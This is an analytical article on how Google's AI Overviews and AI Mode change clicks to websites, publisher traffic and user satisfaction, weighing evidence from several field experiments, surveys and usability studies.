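Google showed an overview on 42% of searches, so websites would lose about 10 clicks per 100 searches (42 × 0.23). People with Standard Search made 52 clicks per 100 searches of all kinds. Without overviews, websites would have had about 62 clicks, so they lost roughly a sixth.

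Google showed no overview on the other 58% of searches, so the extension had nothing to hide and click rates in the two arms should have been similar. They were, at 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be chance.

Fewer clicks per search would matter less if overviews led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful increase. Their count of each person's total clicks is more convincing evidence that any extra searching did not make up for the loss. Over the two weeks, people with Standard Search made about 16 clicks from searches with overviews, and people whose overviews were hidden made 7.6 more.

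The June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. The 34.5% is a relative increase. According to PPC Land, 54% of searches without overviews and 73% of searches with them ended without a click, a difference of 19 percentage points. The revised click rates are 0.62 per search without overviews and 0.37 with them. Overviews appeared on 41% of searches, so the loss is still about 10 clicks per 100 searches.

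The revision also includes a second period, in which Agarwal and Sen swapped the first two arms. About 60% of participants had kept the extension after collecting their payment. Those who lost their overviews began to click more, and those who gained them clicked less. A hidden difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain that pattern.

The two field experiments also agree closely. In the April draft, hiding overviews raised the share of all searches with a click from 40% to 50%. Wang and colleagues found a rise of 8.8 points when they removed Google's AI features.

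### Were the lost clicks shallow?

For searches that triggered an overview, the June revision compares what people did after clicking, with and without the overview shown. It measures whether they pressed the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, and how long they spent there in total. The first two measures come close to Google's definition of a quality click, one where the user doesn't quickly click back.

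None of the three differed significantly between the arms. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in both arms about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

A rough calculation shows that this fits Google's account poorly. In every 100 searches that trigger an overview, people who see the overviews make 37 clicks, about 7 of which lead to visits of under ten seconds. Hiding the overviews adds 25 clicks, for a total of 62. If all 25 led to visits that short, short visits would make up 51% of the total. If half did, the share would be 31%. The actual share was about 18%, which implies that only four or five of the 25 lost clicks would have led to short visits.

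Google is right that many visits are shallow, since a return rate of four in ten is high. But the remaining visits were just as likely to be shallow as the lost ones, so Overviews seem to have removed good and bad visits at about the same rate.

Google could still be partly right if overviews removed many shallow visits and also shortened some of those that remained, leaving the averages about where they were. Someone who has already read a summary about weeds, for example, may need less time on a gardening site. The experiment can't exclude this, and it could also have missed small differences in quality. Neither possibility would help publishers much, because they would still have far fewer visits and no noticeable improvement in the average one.

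Google may also mean only the clicks on links inside an overview, which made up about 8% of clicks in the experiment. Sen told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that these were too few to study separately and that Google might see a difference in its much larger data. If it does, Google could settle the matter by publishing the evidence.

### What a visit is worth

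The three measures don't show whether a visitor bought anything or subscribed, which Sen also acknowledged. This matters because a site may earn most of its money from a very small share of visitors.

The types of search that lost clicks offer some indirect evidence of whether those clicks had value. Informational searches made up 71% of the total. Hiding the overview on informational searches that triggered one added 0.26 clicks on average. PPC Land reports no measurable change for searches aimed at a particular website or at a purchase, though these samples were smaller. Overviews also appeared on only 15% of searches for a website and 6% of searches for a purchase, compared with 53% of informational searches.

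So Google may well be right that people who are ready to buy still click. That helps shops, but most visitors to a gardening site come with questions about gardens rather than to buy something.

Subscriptions are too rare for an experiment of this size to show whether overviews removed the valuable visitors or the idle ones. The searches with overviews produced roughly 15,000 clicks across the two arms, so if one visit in 1,000 led to a subscription, there would be only about 15 subscriptions in total. Agarwal and Sen add that visits help a publisher become known and learn what its readers want. Those benefits are even harder to measure.

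The lost advertising revenue is easier to estimate. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) use industry figures to estimate that a site with display adverts earns $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views. At those rates, the 25 clicks lost from 100 searches with overviews would have earned websites 22 to 77 cents. Sites generally earn this money when the adverts load, so even a visitor who soon goes back to Google can earn the site money.

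### Whether people missed the overviews

Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants after the two weeks, and more than 90% responded. People whose overviews were hidden and those in the comparison group both gave average scores of about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, with no detectable difference. If the lost visits had been a nuisance, the group with hidden overviews should have found searching more tedious.

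Agarwal's explanation is that people use whatever Google puts at the top of the page. If an overview there answers the question, they stop, and if there is no overview, they are just as happy to open a link. The results by position fit this explanation. Overviews at the top of the page cut clicks per search from 0.60 to 0.32, while those lower down made no difference. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind.

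People in the survey were equally satisfied with or without overviews, so Google can't easily argue that overviews spared people a lot of pointless clicking, and publishers can't argue that readers noticed any harm from missing their pages. Most of the measurable value of the lost visits was to the websites.

Agarwal accepts that a survey at the end of two weeks could miss a small gain in convenience. Few people would remember saving ten seconds on a search days earlier. But the survey could detect larger differences, since people in the AI Mode group gave much lower scores.

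### The AI Mode arm

People made 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, a little under a third fewer than in Standard Search (0.52 in the April draft and 0.53 in the June revision). In the April draft, 70% of AI Mode searches ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 60% in Standard Search.

Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it included, and credited it with every click that followed. This tends to raise AI Mode's click rate, which was still the lowest of the three arms. This counting method may also help explain why their 10-point gap is smaller than the 18.8 points Wang and colleagues found.

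In the June revision, AI Mode users rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people with Standard Search did, information quality 1.15 points lower, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. These are very large differences on a five-point scale where the usual score was about 4.

Agarwal and Sen nevertheless call all the AI Mode results exploratory, because so many participants left the AI Mode group or evaded AI Mode. They counted a participant as having left once that person uninstalled the extension or first used another extension to make Google show a plain page of links. They had assigned the fewest people to AI Mode partly because of this risk.

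People left the other two arms at similar rates, so those who remained were comparable. In the AI Mode arm, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, dropouts may have made the fall in clicks look larger than it was. The survey is probably biased in AI Mode's favour, because the people who disliked AI Mode most were the least likely to stay until the end.

The published comparison of click quality covers only the first two arms. Nobody has yet shown whether the visits that AI Mode removes are as good as the ones it leaves. If its longer answers replace serious reading as well as quick checks, the lost visits might be worth more than those lost to overviews, but this is a guess.

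The two products have also become more alike since the experiment. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 Google began to expand overviews automatically for some searches, with a longer answer and a box for follow-up questions already open. Agarwal and Sen tested the shorter version, which left more room for links. The expanded version may well take more clicks from websites, but their experiment can't show how many.

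### Pew and Wikipedia

Two other studies measured lost visits but did not assign users to different versions of Google, so they are weaker evidence that overviews caused the loss. Neither tested the quality of those visits.

Pew's panel clicked on a result about half as often when a page had an overview. The follow-up, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used a regression that controlled for a query's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how readily each person clicked in general. For short queries that were neither questions nor sentences, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer queries.

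These controls account for how people phrased a search but not for what they wanted. "Capital of Mongolia" and "best walking boots" are much the same on these measures, though a summary can completely answer only the first. The researchers also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025 for searches made in March, so they may have recorded overviews that some people never saw.

Pew's panel also stopped browsing after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. People may have stopped because they had their answer or because they had given up, so these figures don't show whether a visit would have been worthwhile.

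Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied Wikipedia, which publishes traffic for each article. They compared English articles with the same articles in languages whose readers mostly did not yet have overviews. If search visits to an English article fell by 10% after the American launch while visits to its German version fell by 5%, they would attribute the difference of roughly 5% to overviews.

The paper's estimate has changed a great deal. The February 2026 version reported a fall of about 15% in daily page views relative to Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese articles. The current version, from October, counts only visits that come directly from search engines and finds a fall of 5.45% relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones.

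In the current version, a separate comparison with the Japanese edition still gives 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. The size of the estimate clearly depends on which language is used for comparison. The estimate would also be distorted by anything else that changed in May 2024 for English readers but not for German or French ones, though the result holds in their checks for moderate differences of this kind.

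The 5% and 39.8% falls are compatible because they cover different sets of searches. Agarwal and Sen measured the loss on searches where an overview appeared, while the Wikipedia estimate covers all search visits to the English edition, including those from readers outside the United States. If overviews appeared on a fifth of the searches that might lead to Wikipedia and cut clicks by 40%, the total loss would be about 8% even if every reader were American.

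Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a loss of around 5% means about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia from search engines each month. That figure excludes any pages those visitors would have opened next. Links between articles account for roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic, but the public data don't show how many of those visits began with a search. The full effect of a lost click is therefore unknown, even for one of the best-documented websites in the world.

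## Whether AI Mode serves users better or worse

A website loses a visit when a searcher doesn't click, whatever the reason, but it matters a great deal to the searcher whether the AI answered their question or the search failed.

### The good-abandonment argument

The kindest reading of AI Mode's missing clicks is that most of them are good abandonment, in which people leave because the page has met their need. The argument goes like this:

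1. People search to find something out or get something done, and visiting a website is only a means to that end.
2. AI Mode can often give them what they need on Google's own page.
3. When it does, they save the time and trouble of opening websites.
4. Most of the clicks that disappear in AI Mode disappear for this reason.
5. So AI Mode leaves people better off, even though they visit fewer websites.

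The first step holds for most searches, though not for someone who types the name of a bank to log in. Reid's example of the next full moon shows that an AI answer can sometimes save people a visit. The argument therefore depends on step 4, and click data can't support that step. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* points out that someone who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

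Researchers have to look at what people do next and ask them what they thought to tell good abandonment from failure. People whose needs AI Mode has met should have little reason to repeat the search on another engine, should rate the page at least as highly as the one they had before, and should return to it for similar questions when they have a choice. Researchers also have to check separately whether the answers people relied on were correct, because people may be happy with a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

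### What people thought of AI Mode

Wang and colleagues recorded their participants' browsing and also surveyed them. According to Lazuk, AI Mode lowered people's satisfaction with Google, their trust in what they found there, and their sense that it was useful and its results relevant to them. It also lowered their sense of "agency", meaning how much control they felt they had over searching, judging sources and reaching the information they wanted.

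Satisfaction and usefulness fell, but they should have held steady or risen if good abandonment explained most of the missing clicks and little else had changed. AI Mode may still have met many needs very well, but if so, it annoyed people enough on other searches to outweigh that.

Agarwal and Sen also found that AI Mode users were much less satisfied than people using Standard Search. Two separate research teams with different participants are unlikely to have both got this result by chance.

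The fall in trust is harder to interpret than the fall in satisfaction. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, but Li and Aral told some people that AI had written it and presented it to others as ordinary search results. People trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it.

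Some of the lost trust in AI Mode may therefore come from knowing that AI wrote the page, rather than from anything wrong with it. But that can't explain the more specific complaints from Wang and colleagues' participants, who said that AI Mode gave them too few sources, with too little variety, and made it difficult to reach particular websites.

The complaint about variety has some outside support. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI results were less varied than traditional ones in every category of information. The AI results also linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. The study covers AI search in general, so it doesn't show how AI Mode in particular compares.

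The way AI Mode works makes it harder to reach a particular website. Someone who types the name of a garden centre usually wants its website, which is often the first link in Standard Search. AI Mode gives them a written answer about the garden centre, and they have to find the right link in it.

### Why the move to rivals matters

The 11.2-point rise in the use of rival search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) is valuable because it measures what people did during their own searches. In a survey, people who know that researchers have changed their search page may give the answer they think the researchers expect. Switching to another search engine also takes more effort than ticking "dissatisfied".

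This evidence also helps distinguish failed searches from good abandonment. A gardener who has found out how to kill the weeds doesn't need to search Bing as well. A few people may have been checking a good answer, but the overall increase is much easier to explain if AI Mode had answered them poorly, or if they expected it to.

Some people wanted ordinary links enough to leave Google for them, but the 11.2 points don't mean that AI Mode would drive away one in nine users. Participants in this group couldn't simply return to Standard Search, so a rival engine was the nearest place to find an ordinary page of links. Outside the experiment, most of them would only have had to click another tab on Google. The result also doesn't show how the larger number who stayed felt about AI Mode, since many people use Google out of habit and may have put up with a page they disliked.

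### How poor is "poor"?

Montti's headline calls AI Mode "a poor user experience". Wang and colleagues' narrower finding is that the experience was worse on average than with Standard Search.

In Agarwal and Sen's survey, participants with Standard Search gave scores of about 4 out of 5. AI Mode scored 1.14 points lower, at roughly 2.9, which is just below the middle of the scale and would be more fairly called "mediocre" than "poor".

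The AI Mode group's average of 2.9 out of 5 could mean that nearly everyone found the page so-so, or that some people liked it and others strongly disliked it. For example, if half the group had been as happy as people with Standard Search, at 4 out of 5, the other half would have averaged about 1.7.

Standard Search includes AI Overviews, and Agarwal and Sen found that people were equally satisfied whether or not they saw these overviews, so the results don't show that people dislike AI answers in themselves. AI Mode gives longer answers than Standard Search and also removes the usual list of links. The complaints about sources and about reaching websites suggest that losing the list caused much of the dissatisfaction.

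### Was the test fair to AI Mode?

Part of the drop in satisfaction may be irritation at losing the old search page. People often dislike changes that someone else makes to a familiar tool, and participants sent to AI Mode for every search could not miss the change, while most of those whose overviews were removed did not notice. Measuring the effect of irritation would require another group with an equally unfamiliar page but no AI, which neither experiment included. Irritation probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because people who merely disliked the change would have had little reason to complain about the variety of sources in particular.

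The week of using only AI Mode that Dobler describes may also be too short for people to learn to phrase questions well. Agarwal and Sen's experiment still found a large drop after two weeks, so the dislike doesn't seem to wear off in that time. But they surveyed people only at the end, so they can't tell whether opinions were improving by then.

Li and Aral found that people who often used generative AI trusted its search results more than people who rarely or never did. Only a longer experiment could show whether using AI increases trust or whether people who already trust AI use it more often.

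A more serious problem is that the experimenters imposed AI Mode on searches it suits badly, such as those for a particular website. Google rarely answers these with AI on its ordinary results page. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries, AI answers appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those aimed at a particular website.

AI Mode can improve most searches and still lower a person's average satisfaction. Suppose a person makes 100 searches, 70 to answer questions and 30 to reach a known website. If AI Mode raises their satisfaction with the questions from 4 to 4.5 but lowers it for the website searches from 5 to 2, the average falls from 4.3 to 3.75. People who remember annoyances more vividly than small conveniences would report an even larger fall.

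This objection explains the result, but a Google that sends every search to AI Mode would still serve people worse, at least as AI Mode worked in 2026. Google may move in this direction. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that AI Mode would be a separate tab, but that "as features work, we'll keep migrating it to the main page" (quoted in Indig and Johnson, 2025, *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals*). If Google instead keeps AI Mode for the questions it answers well and shows links for the rest, the experiments are much weaker evidence of what people will think of it.

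### The people who choose AI Mode

Google can counter these results with Reid's claim that people are happier with Search. AI Mode also had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

Reid's statement and the experiments can both be right because they are about different people. People who choose to open AI Mode tend to like AI answers and bring questions that suit it. Experiments that assign people at random also include those who would not have chosen it.

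For example, suppose that 10 people in 100 would rate AI Mode 5 out of 5, and the other 90 would rate it 2.6. If only those 10 choose to use it, a survey of its users will show an average rating of 5. If an experiment gives AI Mode to all 100, the average will be about 2.8. The survey is a good guide to whether Google should offer AI Mode, but the experiment is a better guide to whether Google should make everyone use it.

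The billion users are weaker evidence of satisfaction than Reid's claim, since someone who opens AI Mode once in a month and hates it still counts. Google also leads people from AI Overviews into AI Mode. A publisher's head of search told Digiday that this route had been rolling out since January and was "now everywhere". Some of the billion will have followed it without particularly wanting AI Mode. Repeat visits by people who can just as easily use the links would be better evidence of satisfaction.

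### Watching people use it

Usability researchers have studied AI Mode by recording people's screens while they carry out set tasks and think aloud. Indig and Johnson reported on 37 Americans who did this in August and September 2025. Each had seven tasks, such as choosing between two sleep trackers or finding out what people say about a drinks company. The sessions produced about 250 usable recordings.

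The median number of clicks to outside websites was zero. People usually spent about a minute on a task and skimmed the answer in more than half of them. About two thirds of all the outside clicks came from two tasks that told people to put a product in a shop's basket. Indig and Johnson conclude that people leave AI Mode only when they are ready to buy.

That goes further than the study supports. People went to shops because they were instructed to, and the study had no group using Standard Search. The participants were also paid volunteers with no real need for a sleep tracker, so they had less reason than usual to check the answer. By contrast, Search Engine Land reports that people in Olivo's study still visited websites on 69% of searches such as choosing a doctor or dentist.

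Citation Labs' 2026 study, *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, compares AI Mode with Standard Search. In it, 48 Americans drew up shortlists for large purchases such as laptops, washing machines and car insurance, completing 149 tasks in AI Mode and 36 in Standard Search. They clicked nothing in 64% of the AI Mode tasks. In Standard Search, about 89% of participants clicked something, and more than half built their shortlists from several sources.

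On the laptop and insurance tasks, which people did on both versions of Google, 88% of shortlists in AI Mode came straight from the AI with no outside check, compared with 21% in Standard Search. The figure for AI Mode across all tasks is less certain, because Citation Labs gives 69%, 74% and 88% in different places, and the counts in one of its tables work out to 80%. The difference between AI Mode and Standard Search is too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

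Both usability studies also have a commercial interest behind them. Citation Labs, which sponsored the study that Indig and Johnson published, sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. The research firm Clickstream Solutions worked on both studies. Citation Labs benefits from a finding that buyers accept whatever the AI recommends, so their agreement on this is less reassuring than it looks.

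The participants' remarks still show how differently people can feel when they don't click. One 25-year-old shopping for a laptop said of AI Mode, "I liked it more than anything else I've ever used for product searching", and praised its speed. Another, doing the same task, said, "this is the information I can rely on, so let's hope it's right". The first seems to be a case of good abandonment, where the user doesn't click because the answer was enough, while the second participant seems to have given up on checking.

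Citation Labs found that participants rarely complained about limited choice, although AI Mode showed them fewer brands. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study did complain about a lack of variety. Over a week, they ran searches that mattered to them, and they probably knew many of the subjects well enough to notice what was missing. Someone who spends three minutes choosing a washing machine for an imaginary friend may never find out which models the AI left out.

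### Satisfied but wrong

People can be satisfied with an answer that serves them badly, so a high satisfaction score wouldn't prove that AI Mode met their needs.

In one task in Citation Labs' study, participants had to find cheaper cover for a friend who had added a teenage driver to a policy. They clicked on nothing in 85% of the AI Mode attempts. One participant favoured Travelers and USAA because the AI gave exact amounts for them and only percentages for two competitors. The participant seemed content with the choice, but the real price depends on the driver, the car and the address. The friend might also be ineligible for USAA, which sells insurance only to people with a military connection and their families.

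AI Mode's answers may also contain errors. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews was not supported by the source it cited. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of false claims may well be lower. The analysis also covered AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, whose longer answers leave room for more unsupported or false claims.

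Source links should protect people from such errors, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found in browsing records that people opened one only about 1% of the times they saw an AI Overview.

Links may even make matters worse by reassuring people who never open them. Li and Aral showed some participants AI answers with references and others the same answers without them. The references increased people's trust in the answers, and did so just as much when the links were broken or the AI had made them up.

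This weakens trust as a measure of how well Google serves its users. AI Mode scored lower on trust, but neither a lower nor a higher score would prove how accurate its answers are compared with the pages people would otherwise have read. To find out, researchers would have to give people questions with known answers and compare how many they get right with each version of Google. Ordinary websites contain plenty of mistakes too, so the comparison might favour AI Mode on some subjects.

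### When the links stay on the page

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* describes a Washington Post experiment in which people responded rather differently to AI answers, which appeared above the usual list of results instead of replacing it. The experiment ran in October and November 2024 with 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom got the AI answers.

Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles in total (1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06). Wang and colleagues found no such increase in searching with AI Mode.

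Users ended their visit after about 21% of searches, with or without an AI answer. If the answers had caused many users to leave, satisfied or annoyed, that share should have been higher for searches with an AI answer.

The share of searches followed by another search, with no article opened in between, rose by 11 percentage points. Some of those users will have thought of a further question, while others will have failed to get an answer to their first. The experiment didn't measure satisfaction, so it can't show how many there were of each.

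People who search a newspaper's website have also come to read news, so they may be more willing to open another article than someone who asks Google about weeds. Still, the Post's readers could ignore the AI answer when it didn't help, because the ordinary results were still below it. People with only AI Mode had no such list, and some went to Bing to find one.

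## How much traffic is at stake in ordinary use

Wang and colleagues sent every search by one group of people to AI Mode and measured how much it reduced clicks per search. Outside an experiment, people mostly choose when to open AI Mode, and so far they rarely do. The total loss to websites is the reduction per search multiplied by the number of searches AI Mode handles, so even a large reduction can mean a small loss if it handles few searches.

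### How many searches go to AI Mode

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) puts AI Mode's share of American Google searches at 0.34% from January to April 2026, or about one in 300. The data come from Similarweb, which records the computer and phone browsing of a panel of people.

In May, Google said that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users. Both figures can be right, because one counts searches and the other counts people. If 1,000 people each made 100 Google searches a month and 300 of them tried AI Mode once, 30% of the people would be monthly users of AI Mode, but it would handle only 0.3% of the searches.

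Google's figure also covers the whole world, while SparkToro's covers the United States and leaves out searches in Google's mobile app. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* describes the 0.34% as searches that "transitioned" into AI Mode. If that means searches that moved there from an ordinary results page, the figure also leaves out those made directly at AI Mode's own address. The true share was therefore probably higher, but even five times as much would be only 1.7%.

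The 0.34% share may also have grown since. Google said in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. If the share doubled every quarter from early 2026 and total searches stayed the same, it would reach about 2.7% by the end of the year and pass 10% in mid-2027.

Newer figures from Datos and SparkToro cast doubt on that growth, at least in the United States. According to Search Engine Journal, they show that AI Mode had 0.13% of visits there and 0.29% in the European Union and Britain, and that its use in the United States was levelling off or even falling. These are shares of visits, so we can't tell whether use fell by comparing them with the 0.34% of searches. But a plateau is hard to reconcile with doubling every quarter, unless most of the growth happened in other countries or in the mobile app. Google may also count every follow-up question, in which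 case queries could rise while visits stayed level.

### From the effect per search to the total

This rough estimate of the total assumes that the 18.8-point fall in the experiment also applies to people who choose AI Mode. At 0.34% of searches, AI Mode handles 34 searches in every 10,000, and about 6 fewer of them lead to a website (34 × 0.188). At 10% of searches, it handles 1,000, and about 188 fewer do.

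The people in SparkToro's data made about 2,320 clicks to outside websites per 10,000 searches. A loss of 6 clicks is about 0.3% of that, too little for a publisher to notice, while a loss of 188 is about 8%.

AI Overviews currently reduce clicks to websites far more than AI Mode does. When Wang and colleagues removed Google's AI features from Standard Search, the share of searches with a click rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 880 searches in 10,000. That is more than a hundred times the loss from AI Mode at its early 2026 share of searches. AI Mode would have to handle nearly half of all searches to cause an equally large further loss.

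AI Mode also can't explain much of the recent decline in clicks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*, SparkToro counted 360 clicks to outside websites per 1,000 searches in 2024 and 232 in 2026, a fall of 128. About 3 in every 1,000 searches went to AI Mode. Even if every one of those searches had lost a click, AI Mode would account for only about 3 of the 128.

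The size of that decline is uncertain because the 2024 figures came from Datos and the 2026 figures from Similarweb, and the two companies track different people. SparkToro mainly blames AI Overviews, but its data don't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of other changes. If the estimated decline is roughly right, Google would have needed about 55% more searches in 2026 than in 2024 to send websites the same number of clicks.

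### Why the effect may differ when people choose

The 18.8-point drop may be too large an estimate for a population that clicks less to begin with. SparkToro's figure of 232 clicks per 1,000 searches means at most about 23% of searches led to an outside website, compared with 40% for Standard Search in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A drop of 18.8 points from 23% would remove about four fifths of the clicks.

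It may be more realistic to assume that AI Mode removes the same proportion of clicks everywhere. If people in Wang and colleagues' experiment clicked through on half their searches in Standard Search, AI Mode cut that by 38%. The same proportional cut would lower a rate of 23% by about 9 percentage points, which roughly halves the estimated loss.

| AI Mode's share of searches | AI Mode searches per 10,000 | Fewer with a click, if the rate falls by 18.8 points | Fewer with a click, if it falls by 38% from 23% |
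|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| 2.7% | 270 | 51 | 24 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 188 | 87 |

The loss of clicks also depends on what people use AI Mode to search for. The experiment included searches for a particular website, such as a bank's, which AI Mode handles badly and which hardly anyone would choose to make there. In the earlier example of 100 searches, all 30 searches for a website led to a click in Standard Search, as did 20 of the 70 questions. If AI Mode cut the clicks from 30 to 20 for the website searches and from 20 to 11.2 for the questions, the overall click rate would fall by the full 18.8 points, but the rate for questions would fall by only about 13. Someone who used AI Mode only for questions would therefore reduce clicks to websites by less per search than the experiment suggests.

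The loss could also be larger than the click rate suggests if one long question in AI Mode replaces several searches. It could be smaller if people who open AI Mode from an ordinary results page have already visited the sites they wanted.

An experiment could settle this by showing the AI Mode tab to one group of users and hiding it from another. The difference in total website visits between the groups would show how much traffic publishers lose to AI Mode when people choose for themselves whether to use it.

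### When Google opens the answer itself

Google has been making AI Mode easier to enter. In September 2025 it added a way to open AI Mode from Chrome's address bar, and it later added one from AI Overviews. Google's *Just ask anything* says that people in the company's tests preferred a search that flows naturally into a conversation.

Google went further in August 2026 by automatically expanding some AI Overviews, which had previously shown only a short extract until people pressed "Show more". Android Authority (2026) traces the first public sighting to a post on 27 August by Chris Long, co-founder of a search marketing agency. Google confirmed the change the next day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026). The fuller answer resembles one in AI Mode and pushes the ordinary links much further down the page.

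A Google spokesperson said the company expands overviews where its systems determine this is most useful. According to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, Google wouldn't say which searches qualify, how many there are or whether it will extend the change. A reporter at The Verge first saw expanded answers on most of his test searches, then found many had gone back to the short version. Google said its research showed that people find the new version more helpful and ask more follow-up questions, but it published no data.

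This matters for traffic because people can now get a long AI answer without choosing one. Agarwal and Sen found AI overviews on about 41% of searches. If Google expanded a quarter of those, about 10% of all searches would show an AI Mode-style answer, even if nobody opened the AI Mode tab.

The extra loss would probably be well below the 188 in the table, because those searches already had an overview that was reducing clicks to websites. In the earlier rough comparison of experimental results, the loss was 27.6 points for an AI Mode answer and 21 for an overview. If expanding an overview adds the 6.6-point difference, websites would lose another 66 clicks when people expand the overview in 1,000 of every 10,000 searches. The real figure could be lower, because the expanded page keeps the ordinary links, although people have to scroll to reach them.

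That would still be about ten times the estimated loss from AI Mode at its early 2026 share. Most of it would not appear in figures for AI Mode's reach, since a person can read an expanded overview without entering AI Mode. According to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*, Google announced in May that it would combine the two features into one AI search experience. As they merge, AI Mode's share of searches will become a less accurate measure of how often people see this kind of answer.

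### How often people click when they choose AI Mode

People who choose AI Mode seem to click far less often than people assigned to it by researchers. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) reports Similarweb data on more than 100,000 AI Mode users from 20 May to 19 August 2025, the first three months AI Mode was open to the American public. Less than about 3% of their AI Mode searches led to a click on a site outside Google. Semrush later found that 6% to 8% of AI Mode sessions led to an outside click, according to TechWyse. In Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group, the figure was 30%.

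The 3% doesn't by itself confirm that the experimental effect carries over to ordinary use, although it is close to the 4% or so left after subtracting that effect, 18.8 points, from SparkToro's 23%. The match is evidence only if the questions people took to AI Mode would otherwise have led to as many clicks as an average search, and they may well not have. If people would have clicked a result for only 10% of those questions in Standard Search, AI Mode can't have reduced the rate by more than 10 points.

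The questions were longer than most. Sussman found that the average first query in AI Mode grew from about 8 words in June and July to 10 or 11 in August. As the experiment suggested, the long queries may come mainly from the kind of people who choose AI Mode. As more people try it, its typical user and question will probably change, and the click rate with them.

Sussman's data have other limits. Clicks often went to sites for programmers, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, which suggests many users were technically minded early adopters. Google was promoting AI Mode heavily at the time, so some people may just have been trying it out. The 3% is supposed to exclude Google's own sites, but YouTube, which Google owns, is among the most common destinations. Sussman works for iPullRank, a marketing agency that advises companies on AI search. Google has since changed the links in AI Mode, so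 the rate may have risen.

People who came to a site from AI Mode looked at three or four pages and stayed for 2.5 to 4 minutes, compared with about six pages and about five minutes for those who came from ordinary Search. This doesn't fit well with Google's claim that AI sends better clicks, though a short visit can be valuable if the person buys something. Sussman suggests that people were quickly checking a claim in the answer, or that some links were broken or led to the wrong page.

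#### When people want to choose a business

Click rates can be much higher for some kinds of search. In Olivo's study for Search Engine Land, people choosing a doctor or dentist visited a website in 69% of sessions. The 52 participants, from the United States and Canada, checked an average of 3.7 results per session, and in 27% of sessions they felt ready to decide from the AI answer alone.

The 69% doesn't show that AI Mode is harmless to clinics, because the study had no group using Standard Search, where the figure might have been 60% or 90%. Participants were also doing tasks that Olivo's team had set, and Olivo sells marketing to healthcare providers. Three quarters of the participants read reviews on a business's Google profile, so much of the comparing happened on Google's own pages even when people went on to visit a website.

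The two sets of data are consistent if searches like these are a small part of AI Mode use. If 69% of them lead to a website and only 3% of all AI Mode searches do, they can make up at most about 4% of the total. The 4% is only a rough guide, because the studies took place at different times and one counted sessions instead of searches. Still, it suggests that Olivo's result is weak evidence of AI Mode's effect on overall traffic.

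### What happened on Reddit

Some sites may gain from AI answers. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied Reddit, where people talk in communities about subjects such as cooking or personal finance. They used the fact that Google bars sexually explicit material from its AI features, so AI Overviews can link only to general communities, while ordinary Search also lists adult ones.

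The study tracked daily comments in 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. It compared adult communities with general ones after AI Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, and attributed the difference in growth to the overviews. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

The gains were more than twice as large in communities built on experience and opinion as in those built on facts. A summary can be enough for someone who wants to know the capital of France, but someone who wonders what it's like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion. An overview can help that person find the discussion, which Zhang and colleagues call a discovery effect.

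After AI Mode launched, the experience-based communities lost most of their advantage. Their advantage in comments became slightly negative, and their advantage in the number of people commenting fell by 59%. Zhang and colleagues argue that people could now ask the AI follow-up questions instead of going to Reddit for details. They tested whether better AI or growing trust in it could explain the change and concluded that neither was the main reason.

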